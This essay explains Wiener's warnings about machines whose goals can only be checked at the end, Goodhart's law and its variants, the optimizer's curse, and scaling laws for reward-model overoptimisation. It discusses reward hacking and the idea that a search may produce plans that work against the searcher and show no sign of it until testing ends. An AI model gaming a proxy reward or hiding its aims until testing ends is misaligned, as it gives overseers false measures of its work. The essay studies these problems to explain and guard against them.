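# Goodhart's Law and Goals That Can Only Be Checked at the End

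## Wiener's argument about goals that cannot be checked until the end

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. Late in his life he wrote about what happens when people give a machine a stated goal that differs from what they want. His argument is related to the later Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety still cite him. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, lists him with Alan Turing among the computer scientists who gave early warnings.

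On page 62 of *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book about points where cybernetics touches religion, Wiener gives the version of his argument that depends on timing. He grants that people can always ask for something other than what they want, but he considers this most serious when the process for fulfilling the wish is indirect and the degree of success is "not clear until the very end". People usually get what they want, if at all, by comparing intermediate results with what they expected at that stage. The feedback then "goes through us", and there is still time to turn back. If the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal, the possibilities for catastrophe grow greatly. Wiener's example is a car that steers by photoelectric devices. He would hate to ride in it on its first trial without a handle to take over if he found himself heading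 for a tree.

### Feedback, proxies and a machine that played checkers

Feedback means using the result of an action to correct that action, as a driver does when she sees the car drift towards the kerb and turns the wheel. Wiener had worked on the idea since at least 1943, when he, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, purpose and teleology". *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) calls it the founding paper of cybernetics.

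A feedback loop compares the result with a target, and a machine can only use a target it can measure. The intended outcome is what people actually want to happen, and a proxy is a measurable stand-in for it. Wiener's remarks on machine translation illustrate the difference. A translation is good if it gives its readers the same impression that the original gave its readers, which no machine could measure in 1964. As a proxy, Wiener suggested having one machine translate an English text into Danish and a second, independent machine translate the Danish back into English, then asking whether a person would recognise the result as equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary, "if not sufficient". Two machines with matching faults, for example, could pass it even if the Danish were very bad.

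The other terms are easiest to explain with Wiener's main example of a learning machine, the checkers program that Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, built in the 1950s. In Wiener's simplified account, the program gives every legal move a figure of merit and plays the move with the highest one. The figure is a weighted sum of features such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. Wiener gives two possible sets of weights, 10:3:2 and 9:4:4. If move A gains one unit of command, while move B gains one unit of mobility and two pieces, then under the first set A scores 10 and B scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the program plays A. Under the second set, A scores 9 and B scores 4 + 8 = 12, so it plays B.

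Optimisation means picking the option with the highest score, and optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for a high score. A policy is the rule that chooses a move for each position. The figure of merit is a proxy because the player wants to win, and command of the board is only a sign that the game is going well.

After a game or series of games, the program learned by going back over the record and adjusting the weights so that positions common in won games scored higher and positions common in lost games scored lower. In present-day terms, the win or loss is a reward, a number used to grade what a learning system has done. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) describes the early reinforcement learning systems of the 1990s to 2010s as prone to reward hacking, scoring well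 on the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome.

In this example, the program adjusted its weights based on a test of the result at the end of the process, and this did not lead to disaster.

### The 1960 article: ataxia, the broom and the monkey's paw

Wiener (1960) made most of the argument four years before the book, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article that grew out of a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. His thesis is that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that they may be "both effective and dangerous" in doing so. He begins by rejecting the common opinion that a machine can only produce what someone has put into it, and must therefore always stay open to human interference.

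Wiener writes that people may well be able, in principle, to eventually understand any machine they build. But he worries that if this takes longer than the machine takes to finish its task, their criticism will come too late to be relevant. Similarly, a driver's senses and muscles take time to respond, so the car may hit the wall before the driver reacts.

Wiener then uses a comparison from neurology to separate two ways of losing control. In paralysis, the muscles do not respond. In locomotor ataxia, the muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up because he receives no information from his muscles, tendons and organs about the position of his body. The operator of a fast machine can be in the ataxic patient's position, with a switch that works but without knowing that it is time to use it. The power to change the machine's course is therefore no protection without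 the information to act on.

Some of Wiener's stories illustrate this point better than others. The sorcerer's apprentice uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom fetch water, cannot recall the spell that stops it, and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener adds that a boy who had to search his master's library for the right incantation might have drowned before he found it. But the apprentice can see the water rising and only lacks the means to stop it, so in Wiener's terms he suffers from paralysis rather than ataxia. The bottle factory is much closer to ataxia, because it produces unsalable stock for months before its owner learns that he should have stopped.

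"The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, illustrates a different point. A couple acquire a talisman that grants three wishes, and they wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then comes to tell them that a machine has killed their son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The talisman gave the couple exactly what they asked for, but they hadn't thought to say that their son should live because it was so obvious to them. In the book Wiener calls magic "singularly literal-minded" and expects the same of automatic machines, above all those that learn. He applies this to war. If officers set a machine to win a war game under a conventional definition of victory, it will pursue that victory even if this means exterminating their own side, unless they have included survival in the definition.

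The article's best-known sentence comes right after the stories. Wiener writes that if people use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with, because it acts so fast and irrevocably that they lack the data to step in before it finishes, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the whole sentence. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) omits the clause about speed, irrevocability and missing data, which does no harm there because the paper is about which values a machine should have. But without that clause, the sentence reads as advice to choose one's purposes well, which is good advice for using any tool, and no longer explains when a mistake in the purpose becomes dangerous.

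Wiener attributes much of the danger to differences in time scale. Humans and machines work at different speeds and, as he says, do not gear together easily. He adds that the same difficulty arises whichever partner is slower. His example is science, where fifty years count for as much as a day in one person's life. An individual scientist sees only a small stretch of the process and has to judge largely by imagination whether it serves the ends they care about. So a slow process can escape correction just as a fast one can. In the 1964 passage about the car, Wiener no longer mentions speed. The problem there is that the process is indirect and nobody can look inside before the end.

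### The premises

Put in order, and with the two texts combined, the argument runs as follows.

1. What people ask for can differ from what they want.
2. People normally notice the difference by comparing intermediate results with their expectations, and while the work is still going on they can turn back.
3. A process that nobody can inspect until it ends takes this correction away.
4. The difference between the request and the intended outcome is then carried through in full.
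5. So anyone who starts such a process needs either certainty about the purpose or a control that works along the way.

The first premise is hard to deny because the typical mistake is an omission. More careful wording helps only with the conditions that come to mind. Wiener makes the same complaint about failsafe devices, which help only against dangers that somebody has already recognised.

The second premise involves several abilities. Someone has to see the work in progress and be able to act on what they see, which is the lesson of ataxia and paralysis. They also need an expectation of how good work looks at the halfway point, because feedback, for Wiener, means comparing intermediate results with expected ones. He never explains why he calls the dangerous processes "indirect", but it is probably because an outsider can watch every step of a roundabout route and still have no idea whether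 the steps lead towards the goal. For example, a checkers program may give up a piece in order to win, and a weak player watching would think the move was a blunder. A process can therefore be opaque, in the sense that observers cannot tell from what they see whether a result is sound, even when they have complete access to the machine.

A closed process can be full of feedback. The photoelectric car constantly corrects its steering, but its devices only compare the car's position with the target they were built around, so they cannot detect that the target is wrong. If the stated goal is a poor proxy, better internal feedback brings the machine to the wrong place more reliably. For Wiener, the process lacks correction by a person who knows what the goal was for. An intermediate review provides this correction, because someone looks at the work in progress while they can still change or stop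 it.

The fourth premise follows from the first three only with two more premises, which the 1964 passage leaves unstated. One is that the machine is effective, since a feeble machine would fail to reach a wrong goal just as it would fail to reach the right one. The other is that the damage is hard to undo. Otherwise, people could wait for the end, see the result, and try again with a better request. Wiener had stated both premises in 1960, in the phrases "effective and dangerous" and "fast and irrevocable".

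Wiener's own examples differ in how much failure they allow. In checkers, the result is unknown until the end, but the rules then leave no doubt about who has won, a loss does no harm, and the next game can start at once. A machine can lose thousands of games and learn very well from the results. Wiener thought the United States and the Soviet Union might be toying with a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. That machine would also face its test at the end, but even one failure would be too many. It could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably destroy humanity first. Its makers would have to train it on war games, whose rules, he says, never catch up with the facts of real war.

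Wiener's conclusion offers a choice between being certain of the purpose given to a machine and keeping a way to intervene. The 1960 article stresses certainty, and the book adds the means of intervention. Wiener knew that certainty is demanding, because a designer who relies on it has to foresee every step of the process. People normally get by with what he calls "tentative foresight", looking a certain distance ahead and deciding the rest when new difficulties turn up. In the pages on translation, he also suggested a more modest arrangement. An expert human translator would act as critic and teach the machine by exercises, as a schoolteacher does with pupils, and the translation office would keep a trusted linguist even after the machine had improved. This arrangement allows some intervention, though through teaching and review rather than an emergency stop.

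Designers can also rehearse, which is a third option besides being certain of the goal beforehand or being able to intervene once the process is running. If they can run the whole process many times where failure does little harm, they can find out what they forgot to ask for. How well this works depends on how closely the rehearsal resembles the real thing, and Wiener's remark about war games suggests that he would not have expected much from it in the cases that worried him most.

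Wiener's claim is also one of degree. He says "most serious" and "greatly increased", not that every goal with a late check ends badly. He also doesn't show that checking along the way always helps. He assumes that the person checking can judge what they see, and that a decision made halfway will be better than one made after seeing the finished result. These assumptions are obviously true for a car heading for a tree, but much less obvious for a long proof or a research programme.

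### Samuel's refutation

On 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article, *Science* printed a reply by Samuel, whose program Wiener had used as evidence. The reply had the same title with "A Refutation" added. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central claims. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, barring the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that follow from these under rules the programmer also specified.

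In his article, Wiener compares machines to clever Greek slaves who must often have ruled their duller Roman masters, and he warns that the catastrophe the novelist Samuel Butler foresaw, the dominance of the machine, is coming nearer. Readers could fairly take this as a prediction that machines will have designs of their own, and Samuel's denial that machines have a will is a relevant reply to that prediction.

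Samuel's objection does not affect the argument set out above, because neither the four premises nor the conclusion mentions a will. The broom could drown someone without wishing to. Samuel also implicitly concedes part of Wiener's case. If the machine acts on intentions "as specified in advance", the outcome depends on whether the specified intention matches the real one, and that is the first premise. We should expect the harm to appear in the subsidiary intentions. The couple with the monkey's paw specified £200, and their son's death was a means to it that they had neither chosen nor ruled out.

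"Put in" also has two meanings here. A programmer puts something into a machine in one sense if the program and the data determine it, and in another if the programmer foresaw it. Wiener accepts the first sense and denies the second. Had Samuel foreseen all the habits that his program would form, he should have had no difficulty in beating it, and for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently, after a day or so of working in. (Wiener admits that Samuel was no expert at checkers, and says that with some further instruction and practice he could win again. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long report for *Fortune*, has the machine still beating him consistently that October.)

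Burck reports that Samuel explained these defeats by saying the program used no technique unknown to people. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel meant this to make the machine's intelligence seem less impressive, and it does. But his explanation also clearly illustrates Wiener's problem with time scales, because a person who needs years to go through a few seconds of the machine's work can't supervise that work while it happens.

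Samuel's more serious objection concerns understanding. According to Burck, he held that machines would do none of the impressive things people predicted until someone had shown them how, that showing them would require still greater understanding, and that human control over a mechanical brain would grow with that understanding. If this were right, the third premise would rarely apply, because anyone who could build a powerful machine would understand it well enough to follow what it was doing.

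This is a claim about how people build machines, and the evidence goes against it. Samuel's checkers program already fits the claim poorly, since he could write the procedure that adjusted the weights without knowing what playing habits would result. In *Computers and the Nature of Man*, Grabiner (1986) reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the point more generally in 1976. He argued that a programmer can get a process to perform a task by trial and error without thoroughly understanding how it does so. Reinforcement learning uses this approach systematically. The designers choose the reward and the learning procedure, and training produces the policy. They understand the procedure, often very well, but that does not guarantee that they understand the policy.

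Burck himself raised a different doubt, in response to David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler. They had warned in *Science* that military computer systems might react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make any judgement. Their worry, too, doesn't depend on machines having a will of their own. Burck replied that such warnings rest on supposition and extrapolation and assume that people will take the worst possible course. A business that handed its judgement over to a computer, he thought, would soon lose out to smarter competitors. This is a reasonable answer for business, where other firms can learn from one firm's failure, but it is much weaker for military systems, because a failure there may leave nobody able to learn from it.

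Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments drafted in 1981 on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation in Wiener's later work, and judged that events had left those fears "largely unjustified". Yet he also quoted Wiener's 1952 view that machines were dangerous because they gave material form to "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had any will of their own, and said that this was still valid. A badly worded wish is surely one of those shortcomings, so the two men were closer on the nature of the danger than the word "refutation" suggests. They disagreed about its size. The record up to 1981 favours Samuel on that point, but most machines in that period were too weak to do great harm with a bad goal. Wiener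 had written in 1964 that only such technical limitations had kept a partial view of human purposes fairly harmless in the past.

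## Goodhart's law: four ways a measure fails once it is pursued

Wiener's argument starts from a gap between what people ask for and what they want. He says little about how the gap arises when the request is a number, such as a growth rate or an exam mark. Economists and social scientists took up that question in the 1970s, after watching governments base policy on a statistic and then find that it was no longer a reliable guide.

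### From monetary targets to a general law

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many targeted a measure of the money supply, which they could influence and which moved with inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account by the economist Charles Goodhart reposted on a central banking blog, reports that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but the breakdown was worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

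At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart, a longtime adviser at the Bank of England, proposed a law to cover this. He said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it half as a joke, and by his own account he based it on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him as saying that this throwaway line has made him better known than perhaps hundreds of more serious articles have.

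*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example from outside banking. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. The correlation depended on customs that held while people were free to buy rings.

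Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a related claim about social statistics, probably before Goodhart did. In his 1976 version, he argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He applied this to school tests. Test scores may be good indicators of achievement under normal teaching, but once they become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and the teaching suffers too.

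The best-known wording came two decades later. *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (Hoskin, 1996) gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's comment on audit in British universities, changed this to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The audits Strathern described were themselves proxies, since they dealt less with students' education than with the institutional arrangements for it.

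Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims, though people often treat them as one. If a country begins to fund its schools by test scores, Goodhart's claim implies that scores will no longer track knowledge as they used to, but not that anyone will cheat or even that pupils will learn less. Campbell's implies that the teaching itself will suffer, and that the harm will grow as more money depends on the scores. Hoskin and Strathern make the strongest claim, which is also the hardest to defend. They use Goodhart's name but leave out his "tend to" and Campbell's "the more", so in their wording becoming a target is enough to spoil a measure.

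### Selecting for luck along with merit

None of these wordings explains why the relationship breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can only act on a proxy for it. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy collapse.

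In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happened to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height helps, so the team will probably be better than a random one, but the players won't be as exceptional at basketball as they are in height.

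The size of the disappointment is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each option has a true value V and a score U = V + X, where X is an error, and that V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Since V and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, they have the same expected value once the score is known. If the score is u, these two expected values add up to u, so each is u/2, which means that on average half of a high score is error.

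Suppose this person now picks the best of 1,000 options by score. The variance of U is 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning score averages about 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6. The winner's true value averages half of that, about 2.3. The table below repeats the calculation for other numbers of options.

| Options compared | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average best true value available |
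|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between the score and the true value widens as the search grows, but the true value keeps rising too, so more optimisation pressure still brings more of what the person wants. This holds even for a much noisier proxy. If the error has variance 9 instead of 1, the expected true value is only a tenth of the score. The best of 1,000 options then has a score of about 10 and a true value of about 1, which is still better, on average, than an option picked at random. The regressional variant alone is therefore not a catastrophe, at least while errors are normal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the highest scores can go with lower true values if very large errors are common enough.

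*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the classification, argues that this isn't Goodhart's law, because the score was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and gets no worse at the top. In the worked example, this is right in the sense that the rule "expect half the score" holds at both u = 1 and u = 4.6. But the correlation between U and V does weaken, from 0.71 across all options to about 0.30 among the top one per cent by score, because the scores there differ so little that their order depends mostly on luck. A firm that hires only top scorers and then checks whether scores predict performance among its staff will find a weak correlation and may wrongly conclude that the test was useless.

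### The optimizer's curse

The same effect occurs in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several actions and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen action will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. In their simplest example, three actions are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten actions, the figure is 1.54.

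*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that works for any distribution. If L is the action that looks best and T is the action that is truly best, then L's estimated value is at least as high as T's, and L's true value is at most as high as T's. So L's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as T's does. Since T's estimate is right on average, L's must be too high on average, or at best exactly right.

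Expected disappointment is greatest when the actions have equal value, since no choice among them can be better than another. If three actions are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the right one 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is lower. Smith and Winkler first reported it as 0.22, but a reader found an error in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, raised it to 0.54.

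Their remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and use Bayes' rule to combine it with prior knowledge of such actions. This pulls high estimates down, as u/2 did above. When all the errors are equally large, it changes the forecast but not which action is chosen. Similarly, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says that the curse is in the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision.

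When the errors differ in size, however, the decision can be bad too. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates err by about $2, and five worth −$20 each, whose estimates err by about $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about nine times out of ten, because only the bad actions' estimates can be far too high. That person loses about $17 on average, whereas someone picking at random would lose $5.

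Bayes' rule fixes this if the decision maker knows how noisy each estimate is and what such actions are usually worth. The ten true values have a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. Starting from those figures, she shrinks an estimate of $96 from the noisy group to about −$3, and an estimate of $12 from the precise group only to just under $12. She then picks a good action almost every time. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that explains the method, objected that the corrected figures still rest on judgements about noise and typical value. If those judgements are wrong, a wide enough search will find the options where the errors are largest.

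### Measures that stop tracking the goal

In the extremal variant, the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds at extreme values of the proxy. Among ordinary people, taller players tend to be better at basketball, but a coach who selected only for height would end up with someone like Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, who needed leg braces to walk and could hardly have played. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. Someone may have fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change at some boundary. Near the ground, for example, wind speed increases with height in a regular way, but the relationship is different above the layer of air that the ground affects.

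Testing the proxy on ordinary cases does not guard against this failure, because the proxy works on those cases. Bayes' rule would help in principle if the starting assumptions allowed for what happens far outside normal experience. *Embedded Agency* doubts that any starting assumptions can be trusted to do this once a search has optimised its proposals to look good under them.

A different remedy is to optimise less. A quantilizer, as the survey describes it, takes a set of actions that people have reason to trust, keeps the top fraction by score, and picks one of these at random. Suppose the proxy overrates the trusted actions by 0.02 on average. Even if all the overrating is in the top 10 per cent, the average overrating there is at most 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. For the top 1 per cent the limit is 2, so the guarantee weakens as the selection gets stricter. The method also needs a trustworthy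 set of actions, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where to get one.

The wedding rings illustrate the causal variant. Couples' plans to marry lead to both ring sales and births, so changing ring sales does not change the number of births. The correlation misleads only someone who intervenes. A demographer who looks for years with high ring sales will still find years followed by many births. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how the same mistake could arise in training a language model. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to score answers may give longer ones higher scores, and training a language model to raise those scores would then produce longer answers that are no better.

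A trial that deliberately changes the proxy and measures the effect on the goal can help, but more data of the same kind does not. Another century of ring sales would only give a more precise estimate of the correlation. Even a correct understanding of the causes may not be enough if planners forget their own effect on them. Manheim and Garrabrant mention an energy planner who uses a good model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many in one area that they slow the wind.

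People's reactions to a policy are part of its effect. The economist Robert Lucas drew a more hopeful conclusion from this than Goodhart did. As Steele explains, Lucas held that economic analysis could still predict the effect of a new policy if it accounted for how rational people would respond to it.

In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal responds to the proxy and makes it fail. The usual example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to kill them. The number of live cobras rose along with the number of dead ones. A measure can also fail this way when nobody has offered a reward. If a supplier knows that an inspector's scale reads too high in damp weather, he can deliver his worst goods on damp days, and the inspector will pass them because of an error that used to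 be harmless. Manheim and Garrabrant link Campbell's law most closely to cases like the supplier's, where people exploit a measure for their own ends.

A statistically better formula does little here, because people will adapt to it as they did to the old one. Keeping the measure secret can help for a while if people can't work it out. Changing what they stand to gain also helps. The authorities could have paid for districts free of cobras, though they would then have needed an honest count of live snakes. Goodhart adds that in his own field, authorities that have set a target want to show they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation that makes the figures look good.

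Adversaries can also arise without anyone introducing them. *Embedded Agency* argues that a search through a large enough space of possible programs or plans is bound to include some that work against the searcher, and that these may give no sign of it until testing is over. It also suggests a rough order in which the variants appear as optimisation grows stronger, with regressional effects first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. This order is an informal judgement, and the cobra example suggests it has exceptions, since people defeated the bounty without powerful optimisation. The practical warning is still sound, because correcting estimates for noise does not stop people from breeding cobras to collect the bounty.

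### A test that covers everything worth knowing

A measure can become a target and remain good, so the popular wording of Goodhart's law, which says that every such measure goes bad, is false. Suppose a teacher teaches to a test that covers everything worth knowing in a subject. Since there is no gap between proxy and goal for optimisation to widen, the teacher can raise scores only by teaching the subject, and a pupil with full marks knows the subject.

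Exams can't test everything, so they use a sample of questions. This works nearly as well as testing everything if the teacher can't predict the questions, because the best way to raise the expected score is then to teach the whole syllabus. But if the same ten topics come up every year, the teacher can drop the others, and scores will rise while knowledge falls.

If pupils can pass a test by memorising model answers to every question without understanding them, the test doesn't cover everything worth knowing, since understanding is worth having too. This makes full coverage a very demanding condition. To know that a test meets it, one would have to know every way of passing without the knowledge, which is much the same as Wiener's demand that people be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. Even a perfect set of questions doesn't stop a teacher from altering the marks afterwards.

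A test can also become less useful because the teaching succeeds. If every pupil masters the subject and scores 98 or 99, a university can no longer use the exam to decide whom to admit. Manheim and Garrabrant give a milder example in which scores on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in that skill, the correlation will weaken, although nobody has been harmed. A weaker correlation therefore doesn't prove that a target has done damage, and people have to look at the goal itself to find out.

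The example supports a conditional version of Goodhart's law. Pursuing a proxy does harm when some ways of raising the score do not serve the goal, and those ways are easier to find or use than the ones that do. This is only a rule of thumb. According to the article on Arbital, nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions.

### When people find out

The time it takes to discover the failure is not part of Goodhart's statement or any of the later ones. A proxy can fail even when feedback is immediate. If an official sees the breeding pens on the first morning of the cobra bounty, he can cancel it that day. The bounty was as bad a proxy as if he had discovered the pens ten years later, but he has paid only one morning's rewards instead of ten years' worth, and far fewer cobras have been bred.

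The same is true of honest noise. Suppose a firm picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 projects each year, as in the worked example, and budgets for a value of 4.6. If the true values show at once, the firm will notice within a few years that it gets about half of what it expects, and it can halve its forecasts. If each project takes ten years to show its value, as when a drug improves a blood test long before anyone knows whether patients live longer, the firm will have started ten projects before the first result comes in. By then its plans will overstate the projects' total value by about 23 units, even though the score is as good a guide as in the fast case. Goodhart's law concerns whether a proxy fails, and Wiener's argument also concerns when people find out and how much they have staked on the proxy by then.

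## How much optimisation a proxy can bear

With normally distributed errors, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of 1,000 options, searching harder always brings more true value, though less than the scores indicate. With many other proxies, the true value rises to a peak and then falls while the score keeps climbing. Anyone optimising such a proxy would want to know where the peak is, or at least how to stop before reaching it.

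### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

Researchers often measure optimisation pressure by how far a policy has moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they divide each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, then average the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's outputs. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law gives a simple case in which someone draws outputs until one falls into a chosen set, and keeps that one. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's original probability. If that probability was 1 in 100, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

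Best-of-n sampling is perhaps the simplest way to put pressure on a proxy. A developer generates n answers, scores them all with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of possible answers that a given answer beats on the proxy. Before selection, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so its density is 1. The winner among n answers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is therefore also the ratio of new to old probability. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n for the winner, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats for n = 1,000, so 250 times as many samples produce only about nine times as much divergence.

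The possible gain grows even more slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that when true values are normally distributed, the best of n answers is on average at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, even if it is chosen by its true value. A little selection can still help a lot. OpenAI reports that best-of-4 sampling significantly improved how people rated WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web.

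Best-of-n also shows how a proxy can help under light pressure and harm under heavy pressure. Suppose a proxy ranks answers well, except that the top 1 per cent by score are bad answers that exploit a fault in it. The winner comes from this group with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4 per cent for n = 4, 63 per cent for n = 100 and over 99.99 per cent for n = 1,000. The proxy is therefore useful for choosing among four answers, but using it to choose among a thousand almost always yields a bad one.

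### The gold score rises and falls

Measuring this effect with people is expensive because it takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a model in place of the people. They took a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

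The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's faults reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Since the divergence is d², the whole gain is gone at four times the divergence that produces the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4.

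The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is good evidence that the decline follows a regular pattern.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the optimised model five times larger hardly moved the peak. Many developers add a KL divergence penalty to the reward, hoping to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. In these experiments the penalty had only the same effect as stopping earlier, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

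Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe number of nats for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. OpenAI's post puts the turning point for reinforcement learning at around 10 nats in the settings OpenAI had studied, such as summarisation, but that figure comes from particular models and proxies.

Independent, normally distributed noise would not cause such a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the range on which the proxy learned to score. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and cautioned against extrapolating the curves to models that can. Because the gold model stands in for people's judgements, the design also leaves out the errors people make when they prefer an answer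 that only looks right.

Later work has extended the result to other methods and larger models. Direct alignment algorithms adjust a model to people's comparisons without training a separate reward model, but they can still over-optimise a proxy, because the comparisons are one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

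*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the useful amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, performance grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K is well above log M, more optimisation doesn't improve performance, so doubling the useful KL budget requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. The formula levels off where the 2022 curves fall, so it is a better guide to when optimisation stops helping than to when it starts to do harm.

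### Proxies that nobody can game

If a proxy had no turning point, developers could optimise it as hard as they liked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It calls a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and unhackable if no switch can do this.

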